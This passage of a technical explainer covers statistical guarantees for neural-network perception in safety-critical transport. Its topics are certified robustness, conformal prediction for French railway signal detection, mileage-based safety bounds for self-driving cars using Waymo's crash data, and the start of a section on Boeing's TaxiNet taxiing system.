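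Researchers summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved that no change within a chosen radius alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give current results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. They use 10,000 test images each from CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger ones in 200.

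| Test images | Largest change to each pixel value (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Training a network to withstand larger changes lowers its ordinary accuracy. The network trained for changes of up to 8 levels mislabels 43% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 16% for the one trained for 2 levels. Computing time also limits what the tool can certify. A wider version of the first network had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but the tool ran out of time on 14.33% of the images. The wider network's certified accuracy was 60.28%, and with unlimited time it could be as high as 74.61%.

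A certified radius for an image guarantees that no change to that image within the radius will alter its label, whether the change comes from sensor noise or from an attacker who knows every parameter of the network. The label can still be wrong, because a network that labels every image "no sign" has an unlimited radius on all of them, including those that show a sign.

On the road, the car has no true label for what its camera records, so engineers can only estimate how often the network will be both right and robust. The 66.04% in the first row is an average over 10,000 images. From that average, an ordinary test-set bound gives at least 65% for new images, at 95% confidence.

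Pixel distance is a poor measure of camera movement, as it is of fog. If a camera moves slightly, many pixels change by far more than two levels, although the scene is the same. One set of queries in the competition covers camera movement in front of indoor objects. The best tools proved 93 of 100, but the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.

Randomised smoothing gives certified radii for networks that are too large for these proofs. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label with probability p, which must be above one half, the label of the smoothed system cannot change within a distance of

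R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The reason is that moving the image by a small distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The two clouds largely overlap, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of its votes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this formula in 2019.

For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. The radius is a straight-line distance over all the pixel values together, so in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could reach it by changing one value by more than half of its range, or every value by about 0.4 of a grey level. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise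 with a second network before classification.

The certificate is again statistical, because nobody knows p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used an exact binomial lower limit that had at most a 0.001 probability of exceeding the true value. A car that processes many images a second cannot run its network 100,000 times on each. It could vote over fewer copies, but it would then sometimes abstain or return a label other than the certified one. If the manufacturer computes the certificates with noise but installs the original network without it, the certificates do not apply to the car.

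## Railway signal detection: predictions with a guaranteed coverage rate

With conformal prediction, unlike a test-set bound, engineers first choose an acceptable error rate. The method then makes the predictions less precise until they miss the truth no more often than that. For a network that draws boxes around objects in camera images, this means enlarging the boxes.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, applied this method to the light signals beside French railway lines. High-speed trains display signals inside the cab, but equipping the whole network this way would cost too much, so drivers on secondary lines still have to look for lights beside the track. A system to help them would first locate the signal by drawing a box around it, then read the signal inside the box. The researchers, some of whom work for the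 French railway company SNCF, dealt only with the first step. If the box cuts off part of the signal, the second step may miss the lamp that is lit.

### From calibration images to a larger box

The engineers need calibration examples, which are fresh images where a person has drawn the correct box around each signal. The procedure below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) and uses a score for boxes from the railway work.

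Each calibration signal gets a score, which measures how wrong the network was. Here it is the number of pixels by which the true box sticks out of the predicted one, on the side where it sticks out most. If the true box extends 3 pixels too far on the left and 5 at the top, the score is 5. The engineers sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

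and α is the miss rate they are willing to accept. In operation, the system enlarges every predicted box by q pixels on each side. The enlarged box is the prediction set, and it contains any signal whose score is at most q.

With 1,000 calibration signals and a target of 90%, α is 0.1 and k is 901 (900.9 rounded up). If the 901st smallest score is 8 pixels, a predicted box of 20 by 40 pixels grows to 36 by 56, about two and a half times its original area.

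### Why the coverage follows

The guarantee depends on the examples being exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent and identically distributed examples always meet this condition.

The next signal the train will meet is statistically interchangeable with the 1,000 calibration signals, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The probability that it is among the 901 smallest is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. In that case, at most 900 calibration scores are below it, so it cannot exceed the 901st smallest calibration score, and the enlarged box contains the signal. If the threshold were the 900th smallest calibration score, the probability would be 89.91%, just short of the target. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

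The argument holds for any network. A poor network has large scores and so gets large boxes, but the coverage is the same. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, although the sets would be useless.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over signals. Once the engineers set the threshold, the actual coverage is fixed and may be somewhat above or below 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of coverage across calibration sets as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so one manufacturer's system might cover 91% of signals and another's 89%.

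*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes how to use the same distribution to calculate the chance of an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 examples, about one set in fifty leaves the actual coverage below 88%. An engineer who needs a stated confidence level, as in a test-set bound, can use a higher threshold. Setting it at the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, but makes the boxes slightly larger.

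### Coverage and box size in the experiments

For their first study, Andéol and colleagues took 1,395 images from cab videos of 25 French lines, using 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. The detector, DiffusionDet, was trained on everyday photographs, with no railway training. Its original boxes fully contained only 10.6% of the signals it detected, although missing a single row of pixels counts as a failure. Adding a fixed margin in pixels raised coverage to 92.1%. A margin proportional to the size of the box gave 89.4%, within the expected variation around 90%. The proportional margin added 37% of the box's height at the top and 21% or 22% on each of the other sides, which made the average box 2.26 times as large.

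*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) compared three detectors in a larger study, using 3,414 images from 41 railway lines. The first study had calculated a separate threshold for each side of the box, using the union bound to split the 10% miss rate into 2.5% per side. This is more cautious than necessary, because the four errors often occur together. The single score described above, based on the worst side, avoids the split. For DiffusionDet with fixed margins, it reduced coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the 90% target, and the sides of the boxes grew by about 53% instead of 88%.

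Runway detection needed much smaller margins in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included Airbus engineers, trained two detectors on synthetic landing images. Both scored above 96% on the usual measure of accuracy, which requires only that the predicted and true boxes overlap enough. When the team also required the predicted box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. Enlarging the sides of the boxes by 11% to 16% raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

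The target coverage was only 70%, and the team measured 74% to 77%, so about a quarter of the boxes cut off part of the runway. The landing system crops the image to the box and then looks for the runway's corners. Its position estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible.

### Signals the detector never finds

The coverage figures above apply only to detected signals, because a missed signal has no box to enlarge. If a detector finds 80% of all signals and its enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, the system covers 72% of all signals. Excluding missed signals also distorts comparisons between detectors. In the larger railway study, YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins, partly because it predicted few boxes and those were accurate.

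Conformal risk control can count the missing signals. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a box contains its signal with any loss between 0 and a maximum B that never increases when the boxes grow. For a margin λ, let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration images. The engineers choose the smallest λ for which

[ n R̂(λ) + B ] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The B in the numerator is the next image's loss in the worst case. With 1,000 calibration images, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average loss on those images must be at most 9.91%.

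The proof again uses the shuffled cards. If the engineers also knew the loss on the new image, they could choose the smallest margin that keeps the average loss over all 1,001 images at or below 10%. No image has a special role in that choice, so the expected loss on the new one would be at most 10%. Because the engineers don't know that loss, they assume the worst possible value, which makes their margin at least as large. A larger margin cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 10%.

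Andéol and colleagues tried three requirements for whole images. Under the strictest, the boxes had to fully contain at least 75% of an image's signals in 90% of images. The second limited the average share of signals not fully contained to 10%, and the third limited the average share of the signals' area outside the boxes to 10%. The table shows how many times longer the sides of the boxes became with a fixed margin in pixels.

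| Detector | Detected signals only | 75% of signals in 90% of images | Average share of signals | Average share of signal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet, no railway training | 1.53 | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| DETR, railway training | 1.61 | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |
| YOLOv5m, railway training | 1.33 | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, no railway training | 1.81 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
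| YOLOv5m, no railway training | 1.35 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

YOLOv5m goes from best to worst when missed signals are counted. Even with railway training, its boxes had to be so large that they would be useless for finding a signal. Without that training, no margin was large enough for either YOLOv5m or DETR, because too many images had a signal but no predicted box. Such an image has a loss of 1 whatever the margin.

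The area requirement gives the most usable boxes but is the weakest of the three. An average loss of 10% could mean that every box cuts off a tenth of its signal, which may be harmless, or that the detector misses one signal in ten entirely. Images without a signal count as a loss of 0, so if a third of the images were empty, an average loss of 10% would mean an average of 15% on the images with signals.

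The way the researchers collected the images probably inflates the results further. They ran an existing detector over the videos, set to report even low-confidence detections, and kept the frames in which it found something. A signal that this detector missed would appear in the data only if it had detected something else in the same frame.

One way to miss fewer signals is to make the detector less selective. Detectors give each box a confidence score and discard boxes that score below a threshold, which was 0.3 in the railway study. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first calibrate this threshold so that the system keeps enough boxes, and then calibrate the margin and a set of possible labels for each box. Engineers can split a total allowed error of 10% into, for example, 5% for position and 5% for labels, as long as they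 choose the split before they see the calibration data.

The team's tests on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 types of object, show the drawback. With the stricter way of counting boxes, the DETR detector kept 26 boxes per image on average, although a COCO photograph contains only about seven labelled objects. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers paired predicted boxes with real objects. Pairing by position lengthened the boxes' sides by only 6%, but each box needed a set of 44 possible labels. Pairing by label made the sides 15 times as long, but one label was usually enough. A mixture of the two gave sides 1.4 times as long and about nine labels per box.

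The method also places no limit on false detections. On a train, each surplus box could mark something that is not a signal, or a signal for another track, and a driver who gets many false warnings may start to ignore them. *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) has since applied the method to railway signals.

### Fog and rare signal types

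Suppose 5% of the images show fog and the enlarged boxes fail on all of them. The system still reaches 90% coverage overall if it covers about 94.7% of the signals in clear weather. The same can happen with a rare type of signal. Engineers would prefer conditional coverage, which means at least 90% coverage for each input.

No useful method can guarantee a coverage rate for each individual image without further assumptions. A camera almost never records the same image twice, so the calibration set contains no other examples of that image. Similar images help only if the network makes similar errors on them, which has to be assumed. Without that assumption, the only safe box is one that fills the whole image. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier proofs that intervals for numerical predictions would have to be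 infinitely long on average.

Barber and colleagues then examined a weaker requirement, coverage for every group that makes up at least a certain share of the inputs. A simple way to meet it is to require much higher coverage overall. If the system misses at most 0.5% of all signals, it cannot miss more than 10% in a group that makes up 5% of the inputs, because 10% of that group is 0.5% of the total. This makes the boxes much larger, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group.

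Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance. The engineers calibrate each group separately, for instance with one threshold for fog and another for clear weather. The method then gives 90% coverage in each group, even if fog becomes more common, provided that foggy images still resemble those in the calibration set. However, each group needs its own calibration examples. If 5% of the larger study's 1,914 calibration images showed fog, there would be 96 foggy images, and the actual coverage in fog would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The system also has to recognise fog in operation, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

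Handling signal types separately is harder, because the system does not know the true type in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that calculates a threshold for each label and puts every label that passes its own threshold in the prediction set. Rare types again need enough examples. IRT SystemX's *FRSign*, an older collection, has more than 100,000 images of six types of French signal. Andéol and colleagues built their own collection partly because they wanted independent images, which ruled out continuous video sequences.

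Adaptive versions predict larger boxes for harder images. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and the engineers calibrate the margin as a multiple of that estimate instead of a fixed number of pixels. A foggy image then gets a wider margin if the network's uncertainty estimate is higher in fog. This often improves coverage on difficult inputs, but the guarantee still holds only on average. If the network makes large errors in fog while estimating low uncertainty, its boxes there will be too small.

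In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another adaptive method, which adjusts the threshold during operation. It enlarges the predictions after each miss and shrinks them slightly after each success, which brings the long-run miss rate to the target even if conditions change. However, it needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A temperature forecast can be checked the next day, but nobody draws the correct box around each signal while a train is in service. Misses can also cluster, for example when the train enters fog, because the method enlarges the predictions only after a miss.

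Even with separate thresholds, the calibration data must still match operating conditions. In *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026), Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues calibrated networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. Each type of object had its own threshold, and the system left pixels unlabelled if their uncertainty exceeded it. In tests of three networks on images from Lisbon and on COCO, a change of data set weakened the control of errors. They therefore recommend continuous monitoring and recalibration. Each recalibration requires newly labelled images.

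### Very low miss rates

All the railway results use a miss rate of 10%, which is far too high for a component on which safety depends. Andéol and colleagues consider it improbable that conformal prediction alone can reach sufficiently low rates. Part of the difficulty is the amount of data. The k-th smallest of n scores exists only if k is at most n, which requires

α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

Guaranteeing a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the threshold is infinite by convention and every predicted box expands to fill the image. The 1,914 images in the larger railway study were too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 5×10⁻⁴.

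Even with 9,999 examples, the miss rate meets the 10⁻⁴ target only on average over calibration sets, and for 37% of such sets the actual rate would be higher. To keep it below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 30,000 examples and a margin large enough to cover every one of them. An ordinary test-set bound requires the same number of failure-free trials for that rate, so conformal prediction saves no data here. The miss rate is also per image or per detected signal, and because successive images are correlated, the engineers cannot simply convert it into a rate per signal passed.

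With either number of examples, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single image determines the margin for every box the system draws. That image may show a rare and dangerous failure, or it may just be mislabeled. Andéol and colleagues found that when a picture in COCO shows many objects of one kind, the annotators often boxed only some of them individually and then drew another box around the whole group. They warn that such inconsistencies can force arbitrarily large corrections, so somebody has to check the highest-scoring images by hand. Removing an image because its score is high would invalidate the guarantee, so the rules for correcting labels have to apply equally to images with low scores.

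## Self-driving cars: how much testing can establish

In the railway example, engineers needed about 30,000 failure-free trials to show a miss rate below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. That number comes from a simple rule, which also shows where plain testing becomes impractical. Self-driving cars are a good test of the rule because by 2026 they had driven enough miles on public roads to settle some, but not all, questions about their safety.

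### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). A clean record is good evidence against a failure rate of p if a system that bad would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

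n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million trials for the same claim. In general, showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials with no failures, 4.7/p with one failure, and 6.3/p with two.

For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, the rule gives three billion hours, or 342 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft.

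*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applies the rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Aviation's target is much harder to meet. At 25 miles an hour, the human rate is 2.7×10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, about 270 times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

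Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same hundred cars some 500 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same comparison would need only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

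### The case against testing for one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

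The two NASA engineers also looked for ways to shorten testing. Developers normally correct each fault they find, and a reliability growth model uses the falling failure rate to estimate how often the corrected program will fail. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

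Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. The resulting figures depend on the versions failing independently. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that engineers could, in theory, test to this level. If a system processes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, and a car's perception system is at least as fast.

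Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the observer starts with no preference among the possible failure rates. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another s hours is then

t / (t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of doing so for another year. A thousand hours of testing can't support a claim about a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also considered growth models, analysis of a system's structure and good development practice. Combining them helps, but not enough to reach 10⁻⁹.

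These arguments still hold for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they are weaker for road deaths, because the target is far less strict and a large fleet can collect miles after release.

### What Waymo's miles have settled

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. The human rates come from police reports, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its vehicle hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the vehicle was properly parked.

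The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, the counterpart of the exact binomial method for rare events, with the human crash rates taken as known.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
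| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The differences in all three rows are too large to be explained by chance, so only a flaw in the comparison could overturn them. To erase the difference for serious injuries and deaths combined, the human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high. The injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the expected number falls to about 700 and the reduction to 74%.

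The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no better than those drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety body, reached a similar conclusion for less severe crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance magazine, gives the count as 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with a human rate based on 222 billion miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the rate in Austin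 was slightly higher than for humans, though the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo's mileage was available.

"Human drivers" here includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right group for judging how Waymo's taxis affect road safety today, but the comparison doesn't show that the taxis drive better than an attentive person in a modern car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that comes closer to showing this, with 90% fewer injury claims than for recent car models. The mileage data also don't allow a correction for the time of day. None of the cities has much snow, and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, so the intervals don't cover snowy winters or other kinds of road.

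### Deaths are still an open question

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that the zero-failure rule requires, but the rule applies only if there were no deaths, and any of the three crashes in the last row may have been fatal. If all three were, the upper limit would be 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

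The national death rate is also hard to compare with one fleet's rate. It divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so a fatal collision between two cars counts once against the miles of both. A taxi company would count the same collision in full against only its own miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a higher death rate than the national figure.

The requirement of 11 billion miles assumed an improvement of only 20%. If Waymo's taxis reduce deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injury crashes, 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Quartz reported that the fleet had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

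### Starting from earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule does not account for anything engineers knew before the test, such as how carefully they developed the system and how it performed in simulation. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a distribution over possible failure rates. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and for very low failure rates the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

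Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London helped develop, requires much less. Engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the rate for human drivers. The method then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement. In this example, it places 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad system is most likely to pass the test.

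Let θ be the prior confidence, a the rate the engineers believe in and b the rate they want to rule out. After n miles without a death, the odds that the true rate is no higher than b are at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((b − a)n).

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. With θ = 0.9, they start at 9 to 1, and 76 million miles without a death are enough, compared with 275 million under the zero-failure rule. With θ = 0.8, the requirement is 159 million miles. With θ = 0.5, it is 300 million, more than under the zero-failure rule, because starting from even odds helps too little to offset the worst-case assumptions.

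The method also assumes 90% confidence, before testing, that the car is ten times safer than human drivers. That figure has to come from evidence other than the test miles, and few developers could show that nine in ten systems built with their process turned out to be that safe. If even one death occurred during testing, engineers would also have to state the lowest fatality rate they consider possible. Otherwise, the least favourable prior would place the 90% probability on a rate of zero, which the death has ruled out.

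### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation can reduce the number of trials needed by producing dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. Suppose the car ahead brakes extremely hard in one encounter out of 100,000, and the self-driving system crashes in 2% of those encounters. The crash rate is then 2×10⁻⁷ per encounter, so a simulator that copied ordinary traffic would need five million runs to produce one crash on average.

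Engineers can instead make the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs. In 10,000 runs they would see about 100 crashes. They then correct for the exaggeration by multiplying each crash by a weight,

w = (probability on the road) / (probability in the simulation) = 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2×10⁻⁵.

Multiplying 100 crashes by this weight and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct crash rate of 2×10⁻⁷. This technique is called importance sampling. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated road users to behave dangerously at critical moments, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

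Using simulation in place of road miles depends on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated car fails when the real one would, which is hard to ensure for cameras in low sun or spray. The second is that the estimates of how often events occur on real roads are correct. If hard braking is three times as common as assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the mistake. The method can also miss a type of failure entirely if the altered traffic rarely produces the situation that triggers it.

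Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, the simulated car avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat the fatal mistakes people make. But every crash in the set began with a human mistake, so the results can't show whether the software makes fatal mistakes of its own.

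### After a software update

All these calculations apply to one fixed system. An update creates a different one, and strictly speaking its test record starts at zero. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that testing supports a direct claim about the final program only if developers leave it unchanged after the last failure. A correction usually improves a program, but it can introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network is harder to judge than editing a few lines of code, because it can change any of the network's answers.

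Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software releases because each release alone would have too few crashes for a comparison. The 82% figure is therefore an average over several years of software, weighted toward recent versions because the fleet has grown. It measures the service's past performance but does not bound the performance of next month's release. To assess a new release, Waymo relies on a separate approval process.

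The amount of driving needed to test a new release depends on the severity of the crashes being measured. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in under four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long.

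Engineers can carry over some of the old evidence if they believe that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. In conservative Bayesian inference, this belief becomes part of the prior. Engineers can support it by replaying earlier failures and near misses, although replays can't find faults in situations that the old version handled well and nobody recorded.

### How the weather changes the bound

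Road conditions can also invalidate old evidence, as more driving at dusk did for the construction-sign network. Suppose a pedestrian detector has an error rate of 0.001 in clear weather and 0.05 in fog. If a share w of its inputs comes from fog, its overall error is

R = (1 − w) × 0.001 + w × 0.05.

With 5% fog this is 0.00345, and with 20% fog it is 0.0108, three times as much.

The engineers can treat each condition separately, as with the thresholds for railway signals in fog. They calculate a bound for each condition and combine the bounds using the weights for the place and season. They need to know w, or at least an upper limit on it. If the manufacturer can guarantee that fog never exceeds 5% of driving, for instance by suspending the service on foggy days, the lower figure holds.

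Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, proposed in August 2026 to do this continuously with data from the road. The three researchers from Fraunhofer IKS divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a separate record for each. The model can run in shadow mode, where its outputs are recorded but do not control the car. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the method assigns

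belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, so a situation with no data starts at 50%. If the car puts the probability of rain at 80%, a failure adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. The method then combines the estimates for all situations into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

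The researchers first tried the method on eight simulated situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, its estimates had settled close to those rates. They then trained a current object detector, YOLOv12, on American driving images and measured how many of the people it detected in another 10,000 images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
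|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector missed three out of four people in fog at dawn or dusk, but the overall average doesn't show this. Those 22 people are fewer than one in a thousand of the total, so finding them all would have raised the average by less than 0.1 percentage points.

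The weighted overall estimate is also 65.3%, because the weights come from the same images. It would differ only for a car that drove in a different mix of weather. The reported uncertainty is about 21 times as large for the weighted estimate as for the simple one, because the method accounts for how little data some situations have.

Herd and colleagues call these figures guarantees, but they are estimates, not bounds. For the foggy images, a 95% lower limit calculated with the same prior would be about 12%. Even this limit assumes that the 22 people are independent, when some may have stood side by side in the same picture. The data contain only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method gives an estimate of 33% for this case, which comes entirely from the prior.

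The researchers found the method fairly robust when they deliberately assigned some evidence to the wrong situation, but that conclusion is too generous for rare situations. If the system mistook just 1% of the people seen in clear daylight for people in fog at dawn, these errors would outnumber the 22 real cases by almost two to one. The estimate for fog would double to about 51%, yet it would look more reliable, because the uncertainty given by the method's own formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

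The number of situations is another obstacle. Ten properties with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and showing an error rate below 0.001 in every one would take 177 million failure-free examples. Engineers therefore have to merge most of the combinations, and a merged category can hide a weakness, as the overall average did. The researchers give the example of people in dark clothing at night.

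Engineers can also choose the categories by grouping images that the network processes in a similar way. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. It uses statistical tests to estimate the remaining error probability and an upper confidence limit. This could reveal a weakness that doesn't depend on the weather, although engineers would still need to know how often each group of images occurs on the line.

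### Staged scenes and ordinary miles

Scenario testing starts with a particular danger, such as a child running out between parked cars at dusk. Suppose a car meets this scene once in 100,000 encounters and fails to stop in 5% of those cases. About 60 staged runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. With randomly chosen encounters, it would take about six million to have the same chance. A bound on the car's average error could be very low despite these failures, because they add only 5×10⁻⁷ to the average.

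Engineers can also learn what to repair from a failed scenario. But they cannot calculate a failure rate from a thousand passed scenarios, because the set of scenarios does not show how often each one occurs on the road and includes only dangers that somebody thought of. Ordinary driving also includes the dangers nobody thought of, at the rate they naturally occur.

Waymo's record shows why those proportions matter. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected with human drivers. They had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Finding that they had become the largest remaining group required data from driving on the road, because a scenario test could have shown only that such crashes happen.

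## A taxiing aircraft: a neural network with an independent safeguard

A safeguard has to limit the harm while a failure is happening. One well-documented attempt to build one for a neural network was for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway without a pilot.

### Steering by estimates

The network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network of this design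 with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. In *SAVER* (2024), which analyses TaxiNet on a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres a second, the formula is

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ,

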